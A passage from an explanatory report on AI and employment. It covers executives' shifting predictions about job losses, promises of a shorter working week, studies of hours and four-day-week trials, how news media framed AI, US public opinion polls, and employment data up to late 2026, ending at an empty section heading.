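Nearly half of the chief executives already expected large cuts four months before Amodei gave his interview to Axios, so the interview cannot have caused that expectation. Their expectations had also fallen by the month Altman and Amodei changed their tone. AI companies may therefore have been following their customers' opinions at least as much as leading them. However, the two figures are 16 months apart, so they don't show when expectations fell.

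The accounting firm KPMG surveyed 400 chief executives of large American companies and published the results in October 2026. International Business Times' *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (2026) reports that 89 per cent expected to employ more people in three years' time. Yet 53 per cent planned to cut jobs in certain areas because of AI. A company with 10,000 employees could do both by cutting 300 jobs in customer service and adding 600 elsewhere.

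About 60 per cent of the chief executives expected only small growth in their workforce, of less than 5 per cent over the three years, or at most 1.6 per cent a year. Three-quarters were reconsidering what they required of entry-level staff, so new graduates could still find it hard to get a job at a growing company. Most (83 per cent) were concentrating on keeping and retraining their existing staff.

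Another survey from May 2026 seems to show the opposite. Crumley, a business columnist, reports that 99 per cent of the executives in it expected layoffs driven largely by AI within two years. Much of the difference comes from the questions. An executive who expects to lay off 20 people because of AI and hire 50 others could truthfully report expecting AI layoffs, no significant reduction and a larger workforce.

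These surveys also depend on how much executives know about AI in their own companies. In a survey by the consulting firm Emergn, around 20 per cent of American leaders said the reports they received on AI projects were more positive than the facts supported. Some said staff kept quiet about failures. A chief executive who receives only good news might expect AI to bring more growth, or allow more job cuts, than it can.

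### Why the leaders changed their tone

Altman said the evidence had changed his mind. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered this as one possible explanation, saying the leaders might have noticed that the labour market was changing more slowly than they had expected. This is a reasonable explanation for Altman, who had expected visible losses among entry-level workers by 2026. It fits Suleyman less well, because he revised his 12-to-18-month prediction after four months, before employment data could have shown whether he was right.

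Autor also suggested that it was "bad business to say that your great new product will destroy the economy". Public opinion of AI was getting worse, and Bezos said that people were afraid for their jobs "because all these smart people keep saying that". Staff who expect software to replace them also have reason to use it as little as possible. This explanation fits the fact that Amodei first made his 90 per cent argument to financial companies, the customers Anthropic was trying to win.

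Politics probably contributed to the change, because AI companies needed permission to build data centres and wanted to influence regulation. Maurice Schweitzer, who studies leadership at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bindley that there was "a political component to what they're trying to do". Bindley cites a poll in which 77 per cent of technology founders wanted America to speed up AI as much as possible, compared with around half of Republicans and 30 per cent of Democrats. Founders who wanted to persuade more voters had good reason to stop predicting mass unemployment.

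Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) and Rogelberg point out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. This explains the shift to reassurance less well than it seems to. Investors who are asked to believe in a market worth trillions of dollars of human work may find the replacement narrative attractive, as the share prices of Block and WiseTech suggest. In June, Amodei also returned to his warning about lasting job loss, although Anthropic had as much reason to please investors then as in May. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft had gone public long before, although Amazon and Microsoft own stakes in the AI companies and would profit from successful share sales.

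No public document shows what any of these leaders privately believed. Altman had a good factual reason to admit that he had expected too much disruption too soon. But the data had been undramatic for years, and several leaders started to sound optimistic within about six weeks of each other. Bad publicity and worried customers better explain that timing.

### Being right about AI and wrong about jobs

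Altman said that his industry had predicted the technology fairly well but had been "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". The first part of that claim has held up. In *AI wasn't overhyped*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI. The public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) were the least accurate. AI experts came closer, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

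Todd said that he, too, had underestimated AI. He had predicted that it would solve 32 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

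AI proved capable and customers bought it, so the leaders must have overestimated job losses because they misjudged how it would affect jobs. McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are very uneven. He found no occupation on the government's list in which people used Claude for every task, and someone still has to direct the system and catch its errors.

Todd's results should also worry anyone who found the summer of 2026 reassuring. Many people had expected few job losses because they thought AI would progress slowly. They have been right about jobs so far, but AI has progressed faster than they expected. If employers are slow to reorganise, as they were with electric motors and office computers, the job losses the leaders predicted may still come, only later than they said.

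For unemployment to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range by May 2030, about 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work than in October 2026, when the rate was 4.1 per cent. That is an increase of roughly 245,000 a month from January 2027, 19 times the average monthly number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026. Unfilled vacancies and graduates who cannot find a first job could account for part of the increase, and Challenger counts neither. Suleyman's prediction has an earlier deadline, August 2027, but it was about tasks, so unemployment figures will not show whether it was right.

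## The return of the leisure promise since 2023

While some executives were warning that AI would take people's jobs, others were promising that it would shorten the working week. Most of these promises were forecasts that committed nobody to shorter hours. OpenAI and two members of the US Congress proposed policies for a 32-hour week. Several hundred employers have given their staff a shorter week at full pay, but in trials that did not test AI.

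### Forecasts by Dimon, Musk and Gates

Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told Bloomberg TV in October 2023 that viewers' children would "probably be working three-and-a-half days a week" (quoted in *JPMorgan’s Dimon Predicts 3.5-Day Work Week for Next Generation*). In November 2025 he expected the change in 20 to 40 years, according to Fortune (2025), and in April 2026 he told CBS it would take 30. Going from five days to three and a half in 30 years would mean cutting hours by about 1.2 per cent a year, twice as fast as American hours fell between 1930 and 1964.

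On 2 November 2023 Elon Musk told Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, that AI would bring a future where "no job is needed" and everybody has a "universal high income" (Taylor, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*). Unlike a basic income, which covers people's needs, Musk's high income would let everyone live well because machines would make goods plentiful. At a Paris technology conference in May 2024 he said that people would work only as a hobby, and put the chance of this at 80 per cent, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*. Like Keynes, he wondered whether people would find meaning in such a life. In November 2025 he told a US-Saudi investment forum that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Said Work Will Be 'Optional' In The Coming Years*).

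Musk did not explain in 2024 how a universal high income would work. By April 2026 he was recommending federal payments as an answer to "the unemployment caused by AI", according to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”*. His promise of leisure had become a proposal for dealing with the job losses he expected. Paying $50,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $13.5 trillion, more than 40 per cent of current US output. If AI multiplied output, the payments would be easier to afford, but the government would still have to tax Musk and the other people who own the machines.

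Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, was more cautious than the headlines suggested. In November 2023 he said that if society eventually reached a three-day week, "that's probably OK". In early 2025 he asked on Jimmy Fallon's talk show, "Should we, you know, just work like 2 or 3 days a week?", as quoted by IFLScience. Fortune (2025) reported this as a prediction that people might work two days a week within ten years. By August 2026, according to Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates was proposing "Human Reserved" jobs, which society would keep for people even if machines could do them. This would protect employment without shortening the working week.

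### Proposals for a 32-hour week

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas. It suggested encouraging employers and unions to run temporary trials of a 32-hour or four-day week, with no loss of pay and "output and service levels constant", quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Employers could then make the shorter week permanent or let staff save up the freed hours as paid leave. OpenAI was also more specific than Musk about money. Fortune (2026) reports that it suggested higher taxes on capital gains and company profits, and possibly taxes related to automated labour.

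OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI itself committed to collecting comments, holding discussions and offering research grants of up to $100,000, along with credits for using its models. The requirement to hold output constant also limits the proposal, because a company that could sell more would have good reason to use the saved hours to produce more.

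In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano announced that they were reintroducing the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act. Takano had first introduced the bill in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and AI had since become a new argument for it. The bill's supporters include the United Auto Workers and the AFL-CIO, which had campaigned for a 30-hour week in the 1950s (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*).

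American employers must generally pay covered workers time and a half after 40 hours a week. The bill would lower this threshold over four years to 32 hours and forbid employers from cutting weekly pay because of the change (Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers*). Employers could still schedule longer weeks if they paid overtime.

Suppose a worker earns $1,000 for 40 hours, or $25 an hour. If the employer keeps the 40-hour week and the same hourly rate, eight hours of overtime at $37.50 raise the weekly wage to $1,100. If the employer cuts the week to 32 hours, it must still pay $1,000. It saves only $100 compared with paying the overtime and loses eight hours of work, so many employers might prefer to keep the longer week. Their workers would get a 10 per cent rise but no extra free time. The bill would also leave out many of the people who use AI most, since many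 salaried managers and professionals are exempt from overtime rules.

### Where a saved hour can go

If 40 people each work 40 hours a week and AI saves each of them one of those hours, together they save as many hours as one full-time employee works.

| Use of the saved hour | What happens | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| More output | The team does about 2.6 per cent more work | The employer, if customers want more |
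| Fewer staff | 39 people do the original work | The employer |
| More checking | The team produces the same amount, perhaps with fewer mistakes | The employer or the staff |
| Rest at work | The team produces the same amount with less effort | The staff, if managers do not object |
| Earlier finish | Everyone goes home an hour early one day a week on full pay | The employer, a union agreement or a law |

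An hourly worker who leaves early usually loses pay, and a salaried worker who finishes early may be given another task. The forecasts by Dimon and Musk omit the decision to turn saved time into free time, although Dimon, as an employer, could make that decision for his own staff.

### Do people who use AI work less?

The best evidence on hours comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots are especially likely to affect, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. By the end of 2024 the two groups' recorded hours had not diverged. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent, or about 45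 minutes in Denmark's usual 37-hour week.

Most chatbot users (85 per cent) said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. AI created some of those tasks, and about 17 per cent of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new work such as checking AI output or fitting AI tools into existing procedures. Official records could still miss people who quietly rested at their desks.

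In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) used a Bank of Korea survey of 5,512 workers to study how generative AI affects workers' use of time. In mid-2025, people who had used generative AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time, excluding breaks and idle time, by 3.8 per cent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Those who saved more time did not report producing more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the time saved mainly as rest during the working day.

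Their figures only partly support this. The share of working time that users spent resting rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, roughly a third of the time saved. People who moved on to a different task would also have reported no extra output on the first one. The 3.8 per cent average saving is hard to reconcile with the paper's results by occupation, where the largest average saving was about 2.8 per cent. The finding that AI gives some workers an easier day still seems sound, and those who saved time were more satisfied with their jobs even when they produced no more.

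Americans in jobs exposed to AI may even be working longer. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used one-day diaries from more than 124,000 people, recorded between 2004 and 2023. It estimated exposure by comparing the tasks in each occupation with the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, a rise in an occupation's exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with an increase of 3.75 hours in the working week. People in the more exposed jobs had less leisure time, especially for relaxing, socialising and travelling.

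An increase of 3.75 hours within about a year seems too large for chatbots alone to explain, since many people in those jobs were not yet using them much. The diaries do not record who used AI, so other changes in office work during 2023 could explain part of the result. The Danish study is better evidence about chatbots because it can identify users. The American study is more useful on bargaining power, because Jiang and colleagues found larger increases in hours where a few employers dominated hiring and workers had less choice.

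Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, found that time saved with AI can turn into more work. They spent eight months in 2025 studying an American technology company with about 200 employees, visiting two days a week and interviewing about 40 people, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* Employees who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so", as quoted in disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken* (2026). Because the study covered only one company, it cannot show how common this is.

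Company directors were more positive in November 2026. In a survey by monday.com, which sells work-management software, 43 per cent of British directors said AI had shortened the working day (Ingham (2026), in *AI has cut daily working time*), and 87 per cent said they now considered AI prompting in staff appraisals. Directors' impressions are weaker evidence than recorded hours, and monday.com benefits from a favourable answer. But the Danish records stop in 2024, before agents were widely used, so working hours may have changed since then.

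### Four-day weeks without AI

Employers had been testing shorter weeks before the AI boom. In 2018 Andrew Barnes offered staff at Perpetual Guardian, his New Zealand finance company, a four-day, 32-hour week at full pay if they got as much done as before. New Labor Forum's *The Four-Day Workweek* reports that their productivity did not fall during the eight-week trial.

Later trials generally used the same bargain, known as 100-80-100, in which workers received full pay for 80 per cent of the time and were expected to maintain full output. One trial put more than 900 workers at 33 businesses on a four-day week for six months. *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026) reports that 97 per cent of the workers wanted to continue and none of the businesses planned to stop. Workers reported less burnout and fatigue. Businesses that supplied figures said revenue rose by 8 per cent during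 the trial.

The sociologist Juliet Schor and her colleagues have since studied the four-day week at 245 organisations with 8,700 employees in eight countries, according to Goldberg (2025). Productivity held steady or improved, and wellbeing rose on all 20 of the team's measures. Nearly all the organisations kept the four-day week.

These results show that some employers can shorten the week without losing output, but not that a typical employer could. The organisations chose to take part, and those that doubted they could fit five days' work into four probably stayed out. They were also small, averaging about 36 employees in Schor's group. Professional and technology firms without unions were over-represented, and the shorter week did not always solve the problem of a faster pace of work (In These Times' *A 4-Day Work Week Sounds Great. How Do We Get One?*). An EU-funded project covering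 around 390 firms and 12,000 workers now plans to examine failed experiments and a large manufacturer as well.

The trials of a four-day week did not test the effect of AI, because their organisers did not compare firms that used it with firms that did not. To do 40 hours' work in 32, people have to produce 25 per cent more an hour, but firms can look for that gain without using AI. When Microsoft tried a four-day week in Japan in 2019, for example, it limited meetings to 30 minutes and five people. The hour and a half that Korean users of AI reported saving is less than a fifth of the eight hours that a four-day week removes.

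### Free time or more income

Economists who expect more leisure point out that a fall in the amount of work need not mean unemployment. Alex Tabarrok said it could mean a shorter week or a longer retirement, in an interview for *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The arithmetic in the article's headline is right. If 40 of 100 people lose their jobs and the other 60 work five days a week, they work 300 days in total, the same as 100 people working three days each. *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* (Baker, 2026) makes a similar argument against Gates, who had told an interviewer that AI would take away jobs.

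This has some historical support. Schor (2025) told a US Senate committee that annual working hours in rich countries fell from about 3,000 to 2,000 between 1870 and 1970, which meant new industries had to replace fewer jobs. But Schor calculates that the United States used less than 8 per cent of its productivity growth between 1973 and 2019 to shorten hours, compared with 25 to 38 per cent in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France.

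The table shows what these shares would mean if AI raised output per hour by 50 per cent and hourly pay kept up.

| Share of the gain taken as time | Working week, starting from 40 hours | Rise in weekly income |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent, as in the US | 38.7 hours | 45 per cent |
| 30 per cent, as in much of Western Europe | 35.4 hours | 33 per cent |
| 55 per cent | 32 hours | 20 per cent |

Even a large productivity gain would leave Americans far from a four-day week unless they changed how they used it. Schor estimates that AI could allow 35 million US workers, or 28 per cent of the workforce, to move to a 32-hour week within a decade.

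Hourly pay may not keep up with productivity, which would make it harder for workers to afford shorter hours. Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG, argues that businesses under pressure from rising costs cannot pay the same wages for fewer hours. Dixon earns money when people go to offices, but the problem is real for a company whose competitors use AI to cut prices. A law or an industry-wide agreement would help, because competitors would have to shorten their working weeks too.

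It is less clear what workers themselves want. In a 2018 survey led by Schawbel, 3,000 employees in eight countries said how many days a week they would work if their pay stayed the same. The largest group, 34 per cent, chose four days, and 28 per cent chose five. That gives a union or a politician some reason to campaign for a shorter week. But many workers can get an extra day off only by giving up pay. *Americans Are Overworked. Could AI Change That?*, in Behavioral Scientist, notes that inequality makes this harder because it strengthens the wish to keep up with others.

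## What news coverage said and what the public came to believe

Most people learn what executives and economists say about AI and jobs from the news. Researchers have analysed tens of thousands of articles to see how journalists present AI, and pollsters have asked the public what it expects. It is difficult to connect the coverage to public expectations, partly because most of the studies of articles measured attitudes to AI in general rather than claims about jobs.

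### How researchers measure framing

A typical study starts by searching newspapers or websites for words such as "artificial intelligence". A search for "AI" also finds stories about Air India, so researchers have to filter the results. Keyword searches also miss stories that use a different word. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched New York Times abstracts from 1956 to 1986 for AI and robots and found no worry about jobs before the early 1980s. Their search missed the debate of the early 1960s, which was about "automation".

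The next step is coding, which means recording each article's features. Fast and Horvitz paid online workers to read more than 8,000 paragraphs that the New York Times published between 1986 and 2016. Three workers read each paragraph, rated its attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale and ticked any hopes and concerns it expressed. The workers agreed 70 per cent of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic. Many recent studies use a language model for this work and have people check a sample.

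Researchers usually score tone as positive, neutral or negative. Older programs count emotional words, so they can misclassify a sentence such as "AI will eliminate dangerous jobs", which contains two negative words but may be good news. Language models classify such sentences better.

Even a perfectly accurate measure of an article's tone would not show what the article is saying about employment. An article about a bank that saves millions by replacing half its clerks with AI can be enthusiastic about the technology and still contain the replacement narrative. An article about criminals who use AI to fake voices is negative but has nothing to do with jobs.

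### Optimism about AI, pessimism about work

In 30 years of New York Times coverage, Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones. Work was an exception. In the last years of the study, the share of AI articles expressing worry about lost jobs rose sharply, while the share expressing hope that AI would improve work fell. The hopeful category included both AI making work easier and AI freeing people from having to work, so the decline covers the productivity and leisure narratives together. The newspaper also published many more articles about AI after 2009, so its readers encountered the replacement narrative more often than the change in share alone suggests.

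*Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence* (Garvey and Maskal, 2020) covered six decades of news, up to 2018, from sources that included Associated Press and Reuters. It found mostly positive coverage and rejected the claim that the media were biased against AI. Worry about jobs could still have grown, because the study measured overall tone.

Later studies agree less about tone, probably in large part because they examined different articles. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) found neutral to positive coverage in 24,827 articles from 2018 to 2023, but about one in eight of these came from PR Newswire or Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) also found more positive than negative coverage, in ten technology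 outlets whose readers presumably like technology. *The guarded engagement loop* summarises a large study of headlines around the world, which found that most were neutral but more were negative than positive.

The scores for the technology outlets also varied a lot within a few months. In April 2024 the average article was 67 per cent positive, but by July more than half of the average article was negative. Journalists probably did not change their minds about AI that quickly, so the monthly figures may depend heavily on a few events or on how the software scored the articles.

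### What changed after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites to compare coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with coverage in the six months after it. Software labelled the kind of situation each sentence described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one reference to danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Two people read 400 of the sentences about danger and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the release and about two-thirds of those from after it.

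The amount of coverage changed even more, from 132 articles a month to 842. Articles that mentioned danger increased from about 50 a month to about 377. If their share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been about 317, so roughly four-fifths of the increase came from journalists writing more about AI. These figures may somewhat overstate the growth, because Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

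These results do not contradict the studies that found a positive tone, since an enthusiastic article can include a warning. They are weak evidence about the replacement narrative because the extra danger in the coverage mainly involved fraud, abuse and vague threats.

### Who supplies the story

The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* argues that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that journalists often accept their claims at face value. In a study of British news from 2018, researchers at the same institute found that nearly 60 per cent of articles on AI were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

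Ryazanov and colleagues describe a study of 30 years of American and British news in which the ten most cited AI scholars received 70 per cent of the space given to AI scholars. Only 6 per cent of the experts were women. After ChatGPT's release, news coverage quoted and mentioned company and national leaders more often. Xian and colleagues cite research that found hardly any views from ordinary citizens, so readers were much more likely to hear about the future of clerical work from chief executives than from clerical workers.

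Some news coverage was not reassuring, despite industry's influence on it. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026), a comparison of evidence from different kinds of source, found that industry reports tended to stress productivity and business opportunities, while the media gave more weight to immediate disruption. This may be partly because executives themselves predicted disruption. Journalists also made some predictions more dramatic, as they had with Frey and Osborne's estimate.

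### Differences between countries and outlets

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared articles from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models state the moral of each article, such as a lesson about risk or progress. North American articles about AI put more emphasis on scepticism, risk and greed than articles from the other regions, and less on prosperity and cooperation.

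Piper and Pearman then checked whether this caution was specific to AI by estimating how likely articles about AI and articles on other subjects were to be negative.

| Region | Articles about AI | Other articles |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33 per cent | 41 per cent |
| China, India and the Middle East | 13 to 15 per cent | 15 to 25 per cent |

North American journalists were more negative than those in other regions about every subject, though slightly less so about AI. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap between North America and the other regions in how often coverage drew a cautionary moral shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. English-language outlets in China or the Middle East may also write partly for foreigners, so they are an imperfect guide to what local people read.

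*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) offers a closer measure of economic worry. It covers articles from 2022 to 2024 that described some harm from AI. Socioeconomic or environmental harm appeared in 45 per cent of these articles in South Africa, 37 per cent in the United States, 29 per cent in India and 25 per cent in Israel. South Africa's very high unemployment might explain its higher share, but the category also includes inequality, cultural effects and pollution, so the figures don't show how much of the difference was about jobs.

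In the United States, strongly right-wing outlets covered these harms least, in 26 per cent of articles. Moderately right-wing outlets covered them most, in 40 per cent, and left-wing outlets covered them in 37 per cent. An earlier study counted emotional words in 7,840 articles from 2019 to 2021 and found liberal outlets more negative about AI, according to PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence*. But its conservative group included the Wall Street Journal, according to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023), and a business newspaper may like AI for reasons unrelated to politics. The studies also measured different things. An outlet can dislike AI because of censorship or bias and still rarely mention the economy.

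### What the public expects

The Pew Research Center asks Americans every year how they feel about the growing use of AI. In June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The concerned share rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has hardly changed since.

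Expectations about jobs have changed more recently. *美国年轻人对AI态度大转弯* (2026), an account of the Pew survey by the Chinese news agency 财联社, gives the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years.

| Age | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 64 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 18 to 29 | 61 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 30 to 49 | 66 per cent | 74 per cent |

Only 5 per cent of adults expected more jobs. Young adults were less pessimistic than average in 2024 but more pessimistic by 2026. For the first time, a majority of them (55 per cent) were also more concerned than excited about AI. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has found the same fear among younger workers. In Pew's 2024 surveys, AI experts were less pessimistic than the public, with 39 per cent expecting fewer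 jobs.

Pew's question is about the whole country, and people often worry less about themselves, so they can believe the replacement narrative without feeling threatened by it. In December 2022, 62 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI would have a major effect on workers in general within 20 years, but only 28 per cent expected a major effect on themselves.

Pew carried out the 2026 survey two weeks after Suleyman joined Altman and other executives in sounding more reassuring. Their change of tone had clearly not undone the rise in pessimism since 2024, but it may have had some effect that a comparison with 2024 cannot show.

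Our World in Data compared five other surveys in November 2026 and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one, so the result does not depend on one pollster's wording. In the AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to protect American workers. This last figure does not measure how many people expect job losses, since someone who expects few might still want workers to have protection.

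American views of AI differ from those in much of the world. A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

### Jobs in the 2026 midterm campaigns

The polls gave candidates of both parties a reason to talk about jobs before the US midterm elections in November 2026. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that most Democrats and most Republicans thought it was important to protect workers, but few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. They interviewed a Minnesota truck driver who worried most about losing his job and imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night.

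According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Ortutay and Sanders single out data centres as a prominent subject in major races. A candidate could point to a data centre and a higher bill, whereas most of the job losses that voters feared had not yet happened. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

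### Does coverage cause the fear?

News coverage of AI and public concern about it both increased sharply after ChatGPT's release. Millions of people also tried the chatbot and could draw their own conclusions about their jobs. Journalists write about what worries their readers, and polls about fear of AI lead to more articles about it. Coverage could therefore have caused concern, responded to it, or increased for the same reason.

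The timing doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Pessimism about jobs increased between 2024 and 2026, after prominent warnings from executives, but the content analyses end by October 2024, so there is no matching data on news coverage to compare with this increase. The increase was also largest among young adults, many of whom were looking for a first job and so had their own reasons to worry. Comparisons between countries are inconclusive too. Americans get more negative news than people in China or India and are more nervous about AI, but the countries also differ in how fast incomes are growing and how much people trust their governments.

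An experiment avoids these problems because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) showed 1,151 people in Germany a short invented newspaper article about robots that work beside people in factories. The article was either positive or negative and dealt with job security, safety or workers' autonomy. Participants then rated such robots in general.

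Readers easily noticed whether an article was positive or negative, but the tone changed their opinions only a little. Those who read a positive article rated the robots' overall value at 60.0 per cent of the maximum, compared with 56.8 per cent for those who read a negative one. The difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Ratings of overall value after articles about job security did not differ significantly from those after articles about safety or autonomy. Brauner and colleagues also write that negative articles made the robots seem riskier, but the averages they print for risk show the opposite, possibly because they are scores for safety.

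Some of this small effect may not be due to framing. In one pair of articles, serious injuries fell by 30 per cent in the positive version and rose by 30 per cent in the negative one, so readers received different facts as well as a different emphasis. But people see many articles over several years, and repetition could have a larger effect than one short text. The experiment also did not measure whether participants expected robots to reduce the number of jobs.

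The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments with American workers, published as *No Rage Against the Machines*. She told some of them how automation was affecting jobs and how it might affect them in future. This convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, so what people read can strengthen the replacement narrative. It did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade, which may help explain why so few people voted on the basis of a fear that most Americans shared in 2026.

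## What the employment data show since 2022

In 2026 most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but any reduction so far was too small to detect in national statistics. The US unemployment rate was about 3.6 per cent when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later it was 4.0 per cent, or 6.9 million people, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes official figures. Economists also watch the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, because most people that age have finished their education and are too young to retire. That share was a little under 80 per cent in November 2022, and Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, puts it at 80.7 per cent four years later.

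About 163 million Americans had a job in September 2026. If AI had put 5 per cent of them out of work and they had found nothing else, 8 million people would be jobless, more than the total number actually looking for work. The unemployment rate would not include any who had given up looking. The share of people aged 16 and over who were working or looking for work did fall, from 62.6 per cent in January 2025 to 61.8 per cent in November 2026. But employment held up among people aged 25 to 54, so most of those who left the labour force were probably older or younger.

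US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses, where AI does little of the work, cut 31,000 jobs, while manufacturers added 13,000, helped by heavy investment in AI. The economist Carl Weinberg called the report "awesomely strong" because he thought almost everyone who wanted a job already had one. However, hourly pay had risen by 3 per cent in a year when prices rose by 3.7 per cent, which is odd if employers are short of workers. Berger treats the loss of 6,000 jobs as ordinary monthly variation, which seems right for a country of this size.

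### The Stanford payroll study

The figure for people aged 25 to 54 leaves out most of those looking for their first job after university. The best evidence about them comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million American employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records for firms that were in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees under 70.

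The three Stanford economists used the task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* to rank occupations by their exposure to AI, then divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The study's headline figure of 19 per cent is the shortfall in the exposed occupations relative to the others, so it is larger than the actual fall. For every 100 young workers in each set of occupations at the start, there were about 89 in the exposed set and 110 in the other at the end, and 89 is 19 per cent less than 110.

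Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues wrote in an August 2026 summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, "We do not see widespread, economy-wide job displacement associated with AI." Brynjolfsson had helped revive the replacement narrative in 2011 with *Race Against the Machine*, so he had no obvious reason to play down job losses.

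Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. Young workers left or lost their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and that rate fell at least as much in jobs highly exposed to AI as in jobs with little exposure. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office work.

The study also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which separates requests that hand a task over to the AI from those in which a person works on the task with its help. In occupations where the share of tasks handed over was one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, but less than 1 point lower for those aged 50 and over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at applying knowledge people have written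 down, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and worse at replacing what people learn from years of practice.

Software developers are the best-known case. In the first version of the study, published in August 2025, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was already nearly 20 per cent below its peak in late 2022. But the gap for young workers hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues leave out all computer occupations.

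### What happened to the 13 and 16 per cent figures

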